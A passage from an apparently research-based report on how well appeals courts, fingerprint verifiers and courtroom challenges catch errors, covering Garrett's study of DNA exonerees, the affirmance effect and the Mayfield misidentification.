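| The trial judge misapplied state rules of evidence | 80 | 6 |
| The evidence was too weak for any rational juror to convict | 60 | 1 |
| The defence lawyer was incompetent | 38 | 4 |
| Police steered an eyewitness towards the defendant | 29 | 0 |
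| The prosecution hid evidence that would have helped the defence | 21 | 3 |
| Police coerced a confession | 16 | 0 |
| New evidence shows innocence, under state law | 16 | 0 |
| The Constitution forbids punishing an innocent person | 5 | 0 |

Often the law gave these defendants no direct way to argue that the evidence was false. A defendant can challenge a confession because the police forced it, but has no constitutional claim on the ground that it is untrue. Twenty of the 133 had falsely confessed. Ten of those argued that the police had coerced them or had failed to give the required warnings, and all ten lost on that point. Similarly, a defendant who says that an eyewitness is mistaken must normally show that the police used an unfairly suggestive procedure, not just that the witness made an honest mistake.

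Claims of innocence faced even higher barriers. The Supreme Court has never held that innocence alone entitles a prisoner to release. In *Herrera v. Collins* (1993), it assumed for the sake of argument that a truly persuasive demonstration of innocence would make an execution unconstitutional. States allow new trials based on new evidence, but many set short deadlines, and Virginia's was generally 21 days after trial. Before DNA testing, most exonerees probably had no new evidence to offer. Finding an alibi witness or an expert costs money, and Garrett told the University of Virginia (2007) that factual claims "require expensive investigation".

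### How the courts answered

For half of the 133 exonerees, a court had referred to the person's likely guilt, usually by describing the prosecution's case as reliable. Judges dismissed errors as harmless in the appeals of 43 exonerees, including 21 whose claims they agreed had merit. In 13 cases, they called the evidence of guilt "overwhelming".

Judges were about as confident when the prisoner was innocent as in the comparison cases. They called the evidence overwhelming for 10% of the exonerees and 8% of the comparison group, and found harmless error for 32% and 26%, respectively.

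Earl Washington's case helps explain how judges could be so sure. When a federal appeals court ruled against Washington in 1993, it stressed that he had supplied details of the crime "without prompting". DNA later proved him innocent, so any details that weren't public must have come to him from the police. A civil jury eventually found that an investigator had fabricated the confession. The appeals judges had the police account of the interrogation but no recording to check it against. The false confession made the other evidence look stronger, and the harmless error rule then gave that evidence more weight.

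Courts refused relief to at least 12 people who were later exonerated, even after DNA tests, some of them preliminary, had excluded them. In Larry Holdren's case, an expert had told the jury that hairs from the crime matched Holdren's. A DNA test later contradicted the expert, but the appeals court decided that the discrepancy was "at most harmless error".

Appeals judges did sometimes notice weak evidence. Eleven of the 18 reversals concerned unreliable evidence at trial, and four more concerned evidence the jury had not heard that pointed to someone else. But half of the reversals in the comparison group also concerned unreliable or incomplete evidence. Either some of those people were innocent too, or doubts about the evidence are a common ground for reversal whether or not the defendant is guilty.

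### Does the comparison hold up?

The comparison group is not a group of guilty people. Garrett could not tell how many of them were innocent, and any who were would make the two groups more alike. The size of this effect is easy to work out. Let *x* be the share of the comparison group who are innocent, and let *s* and *f* again be the catch rate and the false reversal rate, here for innocent and guilty people. The gap between the two groups' reversal rates is then

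s − [x·s + (1 − x)·f] = (1 − x)·(s − f)

Innocent people in the comparison group are unlikely to have hidden a large difference. A true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 9.5 if 5% of the group were innocent, and as 8 if 20% were. The law professor Michael Risinger estimated that between 3.3% and 5% of death-penalty convictions for rape and murder in the 1980s were wrongful.

With only 121 cases in each group, chance could have hidden a moderate difference in reversal rates. The results are compatible with courts reversing innocent people's convictions anywhere from about eight percentage points less often to about seven points more often than those in the other group.

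A more serious problem is that the exonerees are all people whom appeals had failed to free. An innocent prisoner who won an appeal and then an acquittal would not have needed a DNA test, and so would not be among the 200. The comparison group does include people whose successful appeals ended their cases, so the study understates the success of innocent appellants relative to everyone else. If just 16 more people like the 121 had won their appeals and gone free, counting them would raise the reversal rate for the innocent to 27 out of 137, or about 20%, twice that of the comparison group. Garrett acknowledges that nobody knows how many such people there are.

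For this reason, PoliSciData's *Do Appellate Courts Correct Errors?* goes too far when it concludes from the near-identical rates that appeals courts are failing at their basic job. It is also debatable whether finding the innocent is their basic job, since the rules tell appeals judges to defer to the jury on the facts. A judge who upheld an innocent person's conviction may therefore have applied the law correctly. This deference also means that the public cannot treat a failed appeal as a check on whether the prisoner is guilty.

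Of the 133 innocent people, 115 never won a lasting reversal before DNA cleared them, and 93 got no relief, not even a shorter sentence or a further hearing. The exonerees kept challenging their convictions more often than the comparison group did, so a lack of persistence does not explain their losses. Excluding death-penalty cases, 31% of the exonerees went on to state proceedings after their first appeal, compared with 15% of the comparison group, and 17% went on to federal court, compared with 9%. Courts that reversed about one in ten serious convictions also upheld convictions of innocent people, sometimes through several rounds of review, and described the evidence against some of them as overwhelming.

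Evidence from outside the trial record finally cleared these people. In 22 cases, police, prosecutors or the FBI began the DNA testing. Most of the others had to seek it through lawyers or innocence projects, which investigate possible wrongful convictions. The 200 had spent an average of twelve years in prison, and 41 of them needed a pardon, often because no court had the power to release them.

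## Why do appeals courts affirm so often?

Appeals courts in the United States affirm decisions, meaning they leave them standing, roughly 90% of the time, according to Edwards (2019) in *Why Appeals Courts Rarely Reverse Lower Courts*. *Judges Judging Judges* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2024, revised March 2026) puts the rate at about 82% for federal appeals. It leaves out cases that ended on procedural grounds and counts any change to the trial court's ruling, even a partial one, as a reversal.

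Appeals courts may affirm often because trial courts are right most of the time. Appeals judges may also have good reason to trust a trial judge who saw the witnesses, even when they would have decided differently. Or they may favour a decision because it already exists, which would be ratification rather than review. Guthrie and George (2005), in *The Futility of Appeal*, called the pattern the "affirmance effect" and looked for its causes in economics, political science and psychology. We cannot tell these explanations apart from the affirmance rate alone, since any of them would make it high.

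### When affirming is the right answer

Much of an appeals court's work is routine. In Cohen and Dehejia's data on more than 400,000 federal appeals from 1985 to 2020, judges left 72% of decisions unpublished. An unpublished decision settles the case but does not bind later courts. Judges reversed in 10–12% of the unpublished cases, compared with 35–37% of the published ones. They usually publish when an appeal raises a new or important legal question, so the low reversal rate in unpublished cases suggests that many of those appeals had little chance from the start. But the gap exaggerates the difference between easy and hard appeals, because judges decide the outcome and whether to publish together, and they are more likely to publish when they reverse.

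In closer cases, deferring to the trial judge can be the most accurate policy. Suppose a trial judge who watches the witnesses can tell who is being truthful 90% of the time, and an appeals judge who only reads the transcript can do so 80% of the time. If there are two possible answers and the judges' mistakes are independent, they will disagree in 26% of cases, made up of 18% in which the trial judge is right and 8% in which the appeals judge is right. The appeals judge would be right 80% of the time if she always followed her own view and 90% if she always affirmed. Always affirming would therefore be the best she could do with only a transcript, even though her catch rate would be zero.

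On a pure question of law, the appeals court may have the advantage. If three judges with time for research are right 90% of the time, and a trial judge who had to rule on the spot is right 80% of the time, the three should reverse whenever they disagree with the trial judge. *Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang 2011) quotes Judge Calvert Magruder, who thought the main reason appeals judges might do better was that "we have more time for reflection and study". If he was right, appeals judges who lose that time should defer more to trial judges.

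The same arithmetic applies when a person checks an AI system that is right more often than they are. Overruling the system on every disagreement would lead to more errors, so a challenger is useful only if it tells the person something that improves their judgment.

### Changing who won the first time

Psychologists have documented two biases that could make judges defer more than they should. *Status quo bias* is a preference for leaving things as they are. *Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than the same harm caused by failing to act. A judge with either bias would be more comfortable affirming a bad verdict, which was someone else's mistake, than reversing a good one.

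In *Beware of Numbers* (2002), the federal appeals judge Harry Edwards and Linda Elliott replied to research that had used court statistics to argue that appeals courts were biased against plaintiffs. They pointed out that the official database contains very little about what the litigants had argued. They also thought it defied common sense to assume that appeals judges analyse a case as the general public would. Their complaint about the database is sound, because nobody can tell whether an affirmance was lazy or correct without reading the case.

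In the 2019 study, Barry Edwards randomly varied who had won in the lower court, so the strength of the case could not explain any difference in the outcomes on appeal. Law students and political science majors decided the appeals, and whoever had won the first time was significantly more likely to win again. Edwards concluded that this "affirmation bias" may raise affirmance rates by as much as 7 percentage points.

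The experiment rules out the explanation that trial courts are mostly right, but it separates bias from reasonable trust less clearly. A judge's earlier ruling for the plaintiff would normally count as evidence in the plaintiff's favour. The participants may have been giving that ruling sensible weight, especially if they doubted their own grasp of the law. Some of the 7 points may therefore reflect the kind of deference that the rules require of real judges.

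It is also hard to say how well students stand in for judges. A judge has more training, discusses the case with two colleagues and usually has to give reasons, all of which might weaken the lean toward affirming. But unlike the students, a judge also has many other cases to decide and may know the person whose ruling is under review, which might strengthen it. The size of the effect also depends on the cases, because knowing who won can tip a close appeal but makes no difference in one that every reader would reject.

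### Reviewing a colleague

The economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal and Clare Leaver studied real judges in *Bias in Open Peer-Review* (2015). English judges sometimes have to review a decision by a colleague they are about to sit with. The timing of this joint work is effectively random, so the decisions reviewed shortly before it should be no better than the others. The economists still found that reviewers affirmed 30 percentage points more often when they knew they would soon work with the judge under review. The effect was stronger when the two judges held the same rank.

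This is better evidence of bias than the student experiment. A reviewer might have good reason to trust a colleague after years of seeing their work, but next month's timetable has no bearing on whether last year's ruling was correct. The most likely explanation is that people do not want to sit beside someone they have just overruled.

The 30-point effect applies only to appeals in which the reviewer was about to work with the judge under review. If one appeal in ten were like that, the effect would change a court's overall affirmance rate by 3 points. England's senior judges are also a small group who meet often. The problem could still arise in America, where federal appeals panels sometimes include a visiting trial judge whose own rulings the same colleagues may later review. Nobody has shown that the effect there is nearly as large.

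### What happens when judges are busy

In 2002, the US Justice Department tried to clear a backlog of about 56,000 immigration cases by allowing a single member of its Board of Immigration Appeals to uphold a deportation order without giving reasons. Many of the people who lost then took their cases to the federal appeals courts. About three-quarters of these cases went to two courts, the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth Circuit, which includes California. Each court's incoming caseload rose by more than 40%.

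Huang used this flood to test whether overloaded appeals courts defer more, as several judges had suggested. The test used civil appeals on subjects such as copyright and civil rights, and excluded the immigration cases themselves. Immigration appeals go straight from the agency to the appeals court, so they could affect civil appeals only by taking up the appeals court's time, not by changing how trial judges handled civil cases. After a lag, reversals in civil appeals fell in both circuits, while the reversal rate in the other circuits stayed roughly flat.

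A shortage of judges on the Second Circuit a few years earlier gave Huang a second test. By the spring of 1998, five of the court's thirteen seats were empty because the Senate was not confirming the president's nominees. Civil reversals fell as the vacancies built up and recovered once the Senate filled four of the seats later that year. A change in the court's politics can't easily explain this, because the court became more Democratic both when reversals fell and when they rose. Most of the judges who left were Republican appointees, and all four replacements were Democratic appointees.

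Huang also checked whether the civil appeals being filed had become weaker. The number of filings declined gently, as it did elsewhere, and the result held after excluding cases in which someone had no lawyer or the federal government was a party. Litigants apparently did not notice that their chances had changed, since they kept appealing at much the same rate.

The data do not identify individual judges, so they can't show how a heavier workload led to fewer reversals. Judges may have looked less hard for errors, or clerks and staff lawyers may have screened cases differently. Judge Ruggero Aldisert had warned that courts would affirm some cases because a reversal requires "a time-consuming, researched opinion". Judge Patricia Wald had observed that courts under pressure dispose of too many cases on the ground that a lawyer failed to raise the right point in the right way at trial. This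 nearly always favours affirmance, because the person appealing is the one who needed to object. Judges could do either of these things without consciously deciding to defer, and Jon Newman, a former chief judge of the Second Circuit, told Huang that a conscious change was unlikely.

### A judge's reply

Newman later defended the court in *Response to an Unwarranted Accusation* (Newman, 2017). It answered a different article about the same flood of cases, *Appellate Courts and Caseload Pressure* (Lavie, 2016), which had concluded that the Second Circuit's decisions got worse while the Ninth Circuit coped better. Lavie's main evidence was that the Second Circuit's civil reversal rate fell by 1.3 percentage points. Lavie found that Ninth Circuit judges dissented less often. Huang's figures, by contrast, show reversals falling in both courts.

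Newman accepted the 1.3 points but denied that they showed any decline in quality. Filings in the Second Circuit rose by 66% between 2001 and 2005, but many of the new cases never reached a panel of judges. By Newman's hand count of the court's calendars, panels considered only 16% more cases, up from 1,325 to 1,531 a year. Newman also rejected the idea that judges save time by affirming. A reversal may need to deal with only one good argument, whereas an affirmance has to answer every major argument the loser made. Newman listed reversals of three to seven pages and affirmances of twenty to thirty-five. A small shift in the mix of cases could explain a small shift in the rate, and Lavie had not named any affirmance that should have been a reversal.

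The objection about the mix of cases is weaker against Huang's study, which had comparison courts and a rebound in 1998 that a slow drift in cases would not produce. Newman's page counts don't settle whether affirming saves time, because they come from full opinions that Newman picked as examples, and an overloaded court can dispose of an appeal in a brief order. But Newman is right that fewer reversals need not mean more mistakes. A court that is short of time may make fewer correct reversals and fewer mistaken ones, and neither study measures the proportions. Judges who read a case quickly might even be wise to trust the trial judge more, for the reason Magruder gave.

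### Does adding judges help?

If overworked judges affirm too readily, courts with more judges should reverse more. Howell tested this in April 2026 with about 713,000 opinions from 24 state appeals courts, comparing courts before and after a legislature gave them extra seats. Each added judge went with a rise of 0.50 percentage points in the reversal rate, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.31 points to a rise of 1.31. For a court that gained six judges, this means anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 8. (Howell's table of results gives 0.3 points per judge instead of 0.50, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero.)

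Only four of the courts gained four or more judges at once, so there was little data on large expansions. When Howell looked only at large expansions, the size and even the sign of the estimate depended on what counted as large. New judges may also be more or less inclined to reverse than existing ones, so even a clear result would not have proved that workload was the cause.

Howell then tried to reproduce Huang's finding for the Second Circuit. The two dips in reversals reappeared in the official court statistics that Huang had used, but the number of reversals stayed flat in opinions from CourtListener, a public legal database. Howell attributes the difference to gaps in the database, which has nearly all of the opinions that set precedents but far fewer of the routine ones. The study also used a program to determine from the text who had won, and the program's results differed from Howell's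 own reading in about 14 of 100 opinions.

Bad data may well be the reason, but another explanation also fits both results. The overloaded court may have reversed as often as before in important cases and less often in routine ones. A database of mostly published opinions would then show no change, even if it had no errors. The missing reversals would be in appeals that few people outside the case read about. Huang's finding therefore still stands, though it rests on one set of official data about two courts.

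### Which judges hear the appeal

Cohen and Dehejia studied whether reversals depend on which judges hear the appeal. Federal appeals go to three-judge panels, which courts assign more or less at random. Cohen and Dehejia found no significant differences between the cases heard by different kinds of panel, either in the type of case or in the characteristics of the trial judge. They used the party of the president who appointed each judge as a rough measure of the judge's politics.

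Panels with more Democratic appointees reversed more often. When a Republican appointee had presided over the trial, a panel of three Democratic appointees was 6.3 percentage points more likely to reverse than a panel of three Republican appointees. The difference was 1 point for panels with one Democratic appointee and 3.1 points for panels with two.

Since 2000, the trial judge's party has also affected how often appeals courts reverse. In published cases, panels of three Democratic appointees reversed Republican-appointed trial judges about 1.6 points more often than Democratic-appointed ones. Panels of three Republican appointees did the opposite, by about 1.3 points. The pattern also appears among judges who joined the bench before 2000, so newer and more partisan appointments can't be the whole cause. It is strongest on politically divisive subjects such as abortion and capital punishment.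 Cohen and Dehejia take this to mean that judges are mostly disagreeing about the law, not simply protecting colleagues from their own side.

Two kinds of panel whose reversal rates differ by 6.3 percentage points would have disagreed in at least 6.3% of similar cases. Either the Democratic appointees overturned some correct rulings or the Republican appointees upheld some wrong ones, and quite possibly both. So a reversal doesn't prove that the trial judge was wrong, and there may be no neutral way to say which panel was right in a dispute over abortion or voting rights.

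Comparing panels can't reveal a bias that all of them share. If every judge were equally reluctant to overturn a trial court's ruling, reversal rates would be too low everywhere, but the differences between panels would be the same.

### How much could bias explain?

If Edwards's upper figure applied in full to a court that affirms 90% of the time, the court would affirm 83% of the time without the bias. Bias would then account for 7 of the 90 points, and the other 83 would come from weak appeals, correct rulings and rules of deference. The English result could add a few points in a court whose judges often review people they are about to work with. The surge in immigration cases lowered the Second Circuit's reversal rate by only about 1.3 points, although this measures only the effect of extra work on an already busy court. These figures can't simply be added together, because fatigue, politeness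 and too much trust in the first ruling may all lead judges to affirm the same doubtful cases.

A bias too small to explain why courts usually affirm could still prevent a large share of the corrections they might make. In Edwards's upper case, an unbiased court would reverse 17 appeals in 100 instead of 10, so the bias would block about two in five of the reversals that should happen. Even a bias of 1.3 percentage points would block about one in nine.

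But removing the lean toward affirming would not have helped many of Garrett's exonerees, because the rules themselves required deference. Not every extra reversal would correct an error either, and we can't tell from these studies how many would, because none had an independent way to tell which of the original rulings were wrong.

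## Do forensic reviews and courtroom challenges catch examiners' mistakes?

Unlike researchers who study appeals, those who test fingerprint examiners can tell which judgments are wrong, because they collect the prints under controlled conditions and know whose finger made each one. Their tests suggest that an examiner working independently would catch nearly all of a colleague's false matches. But laboratories often tell the second examiner what the first one decided, and defence lawyers have often not challenged weak forensic evidence at trial.

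### How examiners compare and verify fingerprints

A *latent print* is a mark that someone leaves by accident, like the one on the Madrid detonator bag. It is often partial, smudged or distorted. An *exemplar* is a clearer print that police take from a known person. Examiners compare the two in four stages, which give the method its name, ACE-V.

1. In the *analysis* stage, the examiner studies the latent print and decides whether it has enough detail to be useful.
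2. In the *comparison* stage, the examiner puts it beside the exemplar and looks for ridges that end or split in the same places.
3. In the *evaluation* stage, the examiner declares an identification (the same finger made both prints), an exclusion (different fingers made them) or an inconclusive result.
4. In the *verification* stage, another examiner repeats the work.

American examiners rely on their expertise rather than requiring a fixed number of matching features. Many laboratories, including the FBI's, apply a "one discrepancy rule", under which a single difference that the examiner cannot explain rules out an identification.

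American procedures require verification, a second reading, for identifications, but only some laboratories also verify other conclusions, according to Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020), in *Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?* If an examiner wrongly excludes the culprit, the mistake may therefore never be checked. Verifying only identifications also makes blind review difficult, because the verifier can guess the first examiner's answer. To hide it, the laboratory has to mix in other conclusions.

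### What an independent examiner would catch

The FBI's review of the Mayfield error called for research on examiners' accuracy. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, ran the first large test. They gave each of 169 examiners about 100 print pairs from a pool of 744 pairs. In 520 pairs, both prints came from the same finger. The other 224 were difficult look-alikes from searches of an FBI database covering more than 58 million people.

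Examiners declared a false match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people, or 0.1%. They wrongly excluded the true source in 7.5% of comparisons, and 85% of examiners made this mistake at least once. A later test of 226 examiners on palm prints found 0.7% false matches and 9.5% false exclusions, according to the *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019*. Examiners consider a false match the more serious error and are more careful to avoid it.

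No two examiners in the 2011 test made the same false match, although an average of 23 examined each pair. For five of the six false matches, a large majority of the other examiners correctly excluded the suspect, and for the sixth, most judged the comparison inconclusive. Ulery and colleagues concluded that blind verification should be highly effective against false matches.

A second examiner's independent check would be less effective against missed matches, because examiners tend to miss the same ones. Across all the true pairs in the test, including those with latent prints that examiners set aside as useless, 5.3% of decisions were wrong exclusions. Two examiners both excluded the true source about 0.85% of the time, three times the rate expected if these mistakes had fallen at random (5.3% of 5.3%, or about 0.3%). In one pair, the exemplar was so distorted that 15 of the 18 examiners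 who saw the pair wrongly excluded the true source. A follow-up, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012), estimated that an independent repeat would contradict 81% of missed matches and corroborate the other 19%.

### When two examiners disagree

If a second examiner disagrees with the first, one of them may be wrong, but someone must still decide which one to believe. Most of these disputes would be about correct matches.

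Hicklin and colleagues report that a second examiner reproduced 87% of correct identifications. The examiners in the 2011 test made roughly 3,600 correct identifications, so independent verification would have produced about 470 disputes over correct matches and only 6 over false ones. Usually the second examiner would have called the print inconclusive or unusable rather than claiming a different finger had made it.

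A laboratory could withdraw every match that the second examiner did not reproduce. On this test, that policy would remove all of the false matches and 13% of the correct ones. It would be worthwhile only if a false match did at least 78 times as much harm as the loss of a correct one. That ratio may be reasonable when the fingerprint could send someone to prison and police would still have other evidence without it. It would be harder to defend for a burglary in which the print is the only lead.

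Laboratories settle such disputes in various ways. In the 2011 test, when one examiner declared an identification and another an exclusion, the exclusion was more often wrong, so siding with the more cautious examiner would usually have been a mistake. That would change only if true matches were very rare among the pairs that examiners compared. The tests end before anyone resolves a disagreement, so they can't show how often a laboratory would reach the right answer.

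Some disagreements arise because individual examiners are inconsistent. When Ulery and colleagues retested 72 examiners after about seven months, the examiners repeated 89.1% of their own identifications, only slightly more than the 87% that a colleague would reproduce. Other disagreements arise because examiners differ in how much detail they need to reach a conclusion. An examiner who needs less detail will verify borderline matches that a stricter colleague would reject, so the choice of verifier can decide the result, as the choice of panel can in an appeal.

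Agreement among a few people can also be misleading. Hicklin and colleagues took seven pairs of prints on which 9 to 15 examiners had all agreed and showed each pair to at least 25 more examiners. For each pair, at least one of the new examiners disagreed with the original group.

### Verifiers who know the first answer

The 2011 test estimated what independent examiners would do, but nobody in it verified a colleague's work. *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014) included a verification stage. In the main part of the study, 109 examiners compared 80 latent prints with the prints of known people. They declared 42 false matches, a rate of 3.0%, but 35 of these seemed to be clerical errors, such as choosing the right person but recording the wrong finger. Without those, the rate was about 0.5%. Examiners missed 7.5% of true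 matches, the same share as in the 2011 test.

Pacheco and colleagues then sent some of the identifications to other examiners to verify. These verifiers knew that a colleague had declared a match. The study's "biased condition" used a separate set of prints, for which the verifiers learned that one examiner had declared a match and another had already verified it.

| What the verifier knew | Correct matches upheld | False matches upheld |
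|---|---|---|
| One examiner had declared a match | 487 of 517 (94.2%) | 0 of 15 |
| One examiner had declared a match and another had verified it | 178 of 244 (73.0%) | 3 of 85 (3.5%) |

These verifiers rejected nearly every false match even though they knew that one or two colleagues had accepted it. But most of the false matches in the study were clerical errors, which are easy to spot because a verifier who looks at the wrong finger will see that it does not fit. The 85 decisions also cover fewer than 85 separate mistakes, because several people reviewed the same false matches. Verifiers in the first group upheld no errors, but with only 15 decisions, that result is compatible with a true rate of nearly a fifth.

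The drop from 94.2% to 73.0% is puzzling. Pacheco and colleagues suggest that knowing the earlier conclusions may have biased the verifiers, but a bias toward agreeing should have made them uphold more matches. Perhaps the verifiers took a request for another verification as a sign that the print was difficult. The two groups also checked different prints, and one set may have been harder to compare even though the average quality was similar. The study had no group of verifiers who did not know the first answer, so it cannot show how much that knowledge matters.

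The results suggest that a colleague's review is a better check than a second look at one's own work. When examiners unknowingly received their own false matches again, they repeated 5 of 16. Other examiners repeated none of 15, as the table shows. The numbers are small, but even a verifier who knows the first answer may be useful because they are a different person.

### How four examiners made the same false match

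The clean records in these tests are hard to reconcile with the Mayfield case, in which John Massey, Michael Wieners and Kenneth Moses all repeated Terry Green's false match. If each of the three had an independent 0.1% chance of declaring a false match, the chance of all three doing so would be one in a billion, so their errors were almost certainly not independent.

The database search contributed to Mayfield's misidentification. A search through the prints of more than 47 million people finds the closest candidates, whether or not the true source is among them, so it returns the people whose prints are most likely to fool an examiner. Ken Smith, who spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints of false identifications, told the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30, and that all but one had come from computer searches. The 224 look-alike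 pairs in the 2011 test also came from such searches, but a resemblance as close as Mayfield's is so rare that a sample of that size could easily contain none.

The examiners then made the resemblance look stronger than it was. Green had marked seven features on the latent print before running the search. After seeing Mayfield's exemplar, Green changed the type or position of five of those features to fit it better. Ouhnane Daoud's prints later showed that Green's original reading had been right for four of the five. Green charted 15 points of agreement, but five of those points matched nothing on Daoud's finger. The Inspector General called this circular reasoning, because the examiners had used Mayfield's print to interpret the blurred one.

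The FBI examiners also explained away evidence against the match. The upper left part of the latent print did not fit Mayfield's finger, and they attributed it to a separate touch, by Mayfield or someone else. There was little sign of one, and the ridges ran smoothly between that part and the rest of the print. Moses, the expert whom Mayfield's lawyers had chosen, also explained the mismatch away. Moses was at first unsure whether that part came from the same finger, then found two features there that were missing from Mayfield's prints and concluded that it might belong to a different finger or person. Under the one discrepancy rule, those two features should have stopped Moses from declaring a match.

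Interpol's guidance on fingerprint comparison says that an examiner who finds a similarity in a blurred area should "play the advocate of the devil" and ask whether a difference in the same area would have counted against the match. The FBI examiners had counted tiny similarities, such as the shapes of pores, in favor of the match, but treated comparable differences as distortion.

Hiding Green's conclusion from the verifier would not have prevented this circular reasoning. A blind verifier would still have seen Mayfield's print beside the latent one and might have read the same false features into it. To prevent that, examiners can write down what they see in the latent print before they look at any suspect's, and the Inspector General recommended that the FBI require this. This practice addresses a different problem from blind verification, and a laboratory could adopt either without the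 other.

The laboratory had another chance to correct the mistake when the Spanish police reported a negative comparison on April 13. Two days later, before anyone had asked for the Spanish reasons, laboratory staff said they were "absolutely confident" in the match. By then the examiners knew that Mayfield was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist. Wieners admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a bland character from television advertisements. The Inspector General thought the laboratory should have found out why the Spanish examiners disagreed and given the prints to someone who had not already taken a position.

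The examiners' agreement also made the error more convincing. Even after the mistake came to light, the FBI stressed in its *Statement on Brandon Mayfield Case* that an experienced outside expert had confirmed the match.

### Does blind verification work better?

After the Mayfield case, the FBI Laboratory announced that it would introduce blind verification and mix in some non-matching prints as decoys. The best comparison of blind and ordinary verification comes from firearms examination, where examiners judge whether the same gun fired two bullets or cartridge cases.

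In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, Scurich and Albright (2026) found only one study of verification by a second forensic examiner, which used real European casework. The odds that the second examiner would disagree with the first were five times higher when the second did not know the first's answer. For example, if examiners who knew the first answer disagreed in 2% of cases, those who did not would disagree in about 9%. Knowing the first answer made more difference when the first examiner had higher professional status than the second, as one would expect if examiners were deferring to their colleagues.

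Scurich and Albright conclude that ordinary verification is worse than useless, because it repeats errors while appearing to confirm the result independently. The European study is good evidence that knowing the first answer suppresses disagreement. But nobody knew the true answers in its cases, so some of the extra disagreements from blind verifiers may have been with correct conclusions, as most would have been in the 2011 fingerprint test. In Miami-Dade, verifiers who knew the first answer still rejected nearly all the false matches they received, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such verification never helps. Even so, agreement is stronger evidence when the verifier is blind, because deference cannot explain it.

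Verification has also failed in firearms cases that should have been easy. In 2024, three examiners at the Rhode Island state crime laboratory declared a match even though the evidence differed in its *class characteristics*, which are measurable features, such as calibre, that depend on the gun's design. A measurement could have shown that the match was impossible.

### Why tests and casework can diverge

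Firearms examiners usually have error rates of 1% or less on the commercial tests that laboratories use to check their staff. They did far worse on a 2023 test from the main supplier, Collaborative Testing Services. The company sent out a bullet from a known gun and asked which of four others had come from the same gun, though none had. One of the four was easy to eliminate because a different type of gun had fired it. On the other three, 19.2% of the answers were false matches, and about half were inconclusive.

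Examiners' error rate rose from 1% to 19.2% in a year, probably because the later test was harder and not because examiners got worse. The test company's president had acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier, but this one was hard. Some participants also assumed that the test must contain a match and picked the most likely candidate. Others received bullets with clearer marks, since a gun does not always leave the same marks each time it is fired. Courts therefore cannot use either rate to determine how often examiners are wrong in real cases. One examiner declared a false match, and the colleague who verified it already knew the examiner's answer and agreed without discussion.

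Examiners may have stronger expectations about the result in casework than in tests. Police sometimes use forms that ask the laboratory to match a bullet to a particular gun, and examiners are told that leads from the national ballistics database need confirming. Examiners also know when they are taking a test and may work more carefully then. But Ulery and colleagues point out that in real cases examiners can consult colleagues, look at the original evidence and return to a difficult comparison, none of which their test allowed. Casework errors could therefore be more or less common than test errors.

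The share of matches presented in court that are false depends on how often the compared prints come from the same person, as well as on examiners' error rates. In the 2011 fingerprint test, where the false match rate was 0.1%, 59% of the comparisons that examiners completed on good-quality latent prints were true pairs, and 99.8% of identifications were correct. A database search may instead give an examiner a list of 20 candidates, of whom at most one is the true source. If one candidate in 20 were the right person, examiners with the same error rates would be wrong in about 4% of their identifications.

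### Forensic testimony that nobody contested

Defence lawyers, unlike fingerprint verifiers, have a reason to want a match to fail. To see how they challenged forensic evidence, Garrett and Neufeld (2009), in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, read the trial transcripts of 137 people whom DNA tests later cleared, from the same group of exonerees whose appeals had mostly failed. Neufeld co-founded the Innocence Project, which has helped many such prisoners. In 82 of the trials, or 60%, a forensic analyst for the prosecution gave *invalid* testimony, meaning a conclusion that the data contradicted or did not support. These trials involved 72 analysts from 52 laboratories, practices or hospitals in 25 states, so a few dishonest people cannot have been responsible for all of the invalid testimony.

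At Gary Dotson's 1979 rape trial, for example, the analyst told the jury that Dotson and the man who left the semen both had type B blood, as did only 11% of white people. But the woman also had type B blood, and the sample contained her fluids as well as the man's. Everything the analyst detected could have come from her, so the test could not show the man's blood type or rule out any man as the source. The laboratory had done the test correctly. A lawyer could have exposed the problem by asking what the woman's blood type was and how it affected the result, but only a lawyer who understood the test would have known to ask.

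Garrett and Neufeld found that defence lawyers rarely cross-examined analysts about invalid testimony and rarely obtained experts of their own. When they did challenge the testimony, judges seldom helped them. In most of these trials, then, the science received no adversarial scrutiny. The defence had a right to challenge the evidence but did not have the money or knowledge to do so.

All the defendants were innocent people whom juries had convicted, mostly of rape and mostly in the 1980s, so the 60% figure does not measure how common invalid testimony is. The study also cannot show how often cross-examination catches invalid testimony because, like the study of the exonerees' appeals, it leaves out defendants whose successful challenges led to acquittal.

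The FBI's review of its old hair comparisons covered a wider group of defendants. Before DNA testing of hair became routine, examiners compared hairs under a microscope and told juries how alike they were. The method could show that a hair might have come from a defendant, but no one knew how many other people had hair that looked the same. In April 2015, the FBI and the Justice Department, working with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, announced the review's first results. FBI examiners had given testimony that helped the prosecution in 268 of the trials reviewed by then. In 257 of those trials (96%), the testimony included scientifically unsupported statements. Of the 28 examiners whose work the review covered, 26 had made such statements in testimony or reports.

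The review counted only exaggerated claims. An examiner who overstated what a comparison proved could still be right that two hairs looked alike, and the defendant could still be guilty on other evidence. But examiners made these claims in open court, where the defence could question them, and the overstatements continued for decades. It took DNA exonerations and a review by people who did not have to win a trial to correct the problem systematically.

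### Do opposing experts help jurors?

If every defendant had an expert, forensic evidence would no longer go unchallenged. But this would improve verdicts only if the challenges helped jurors tell good evidence from bad. An opposing expert might instead make jurors doubt all forensic evidence, including accurate evidence.

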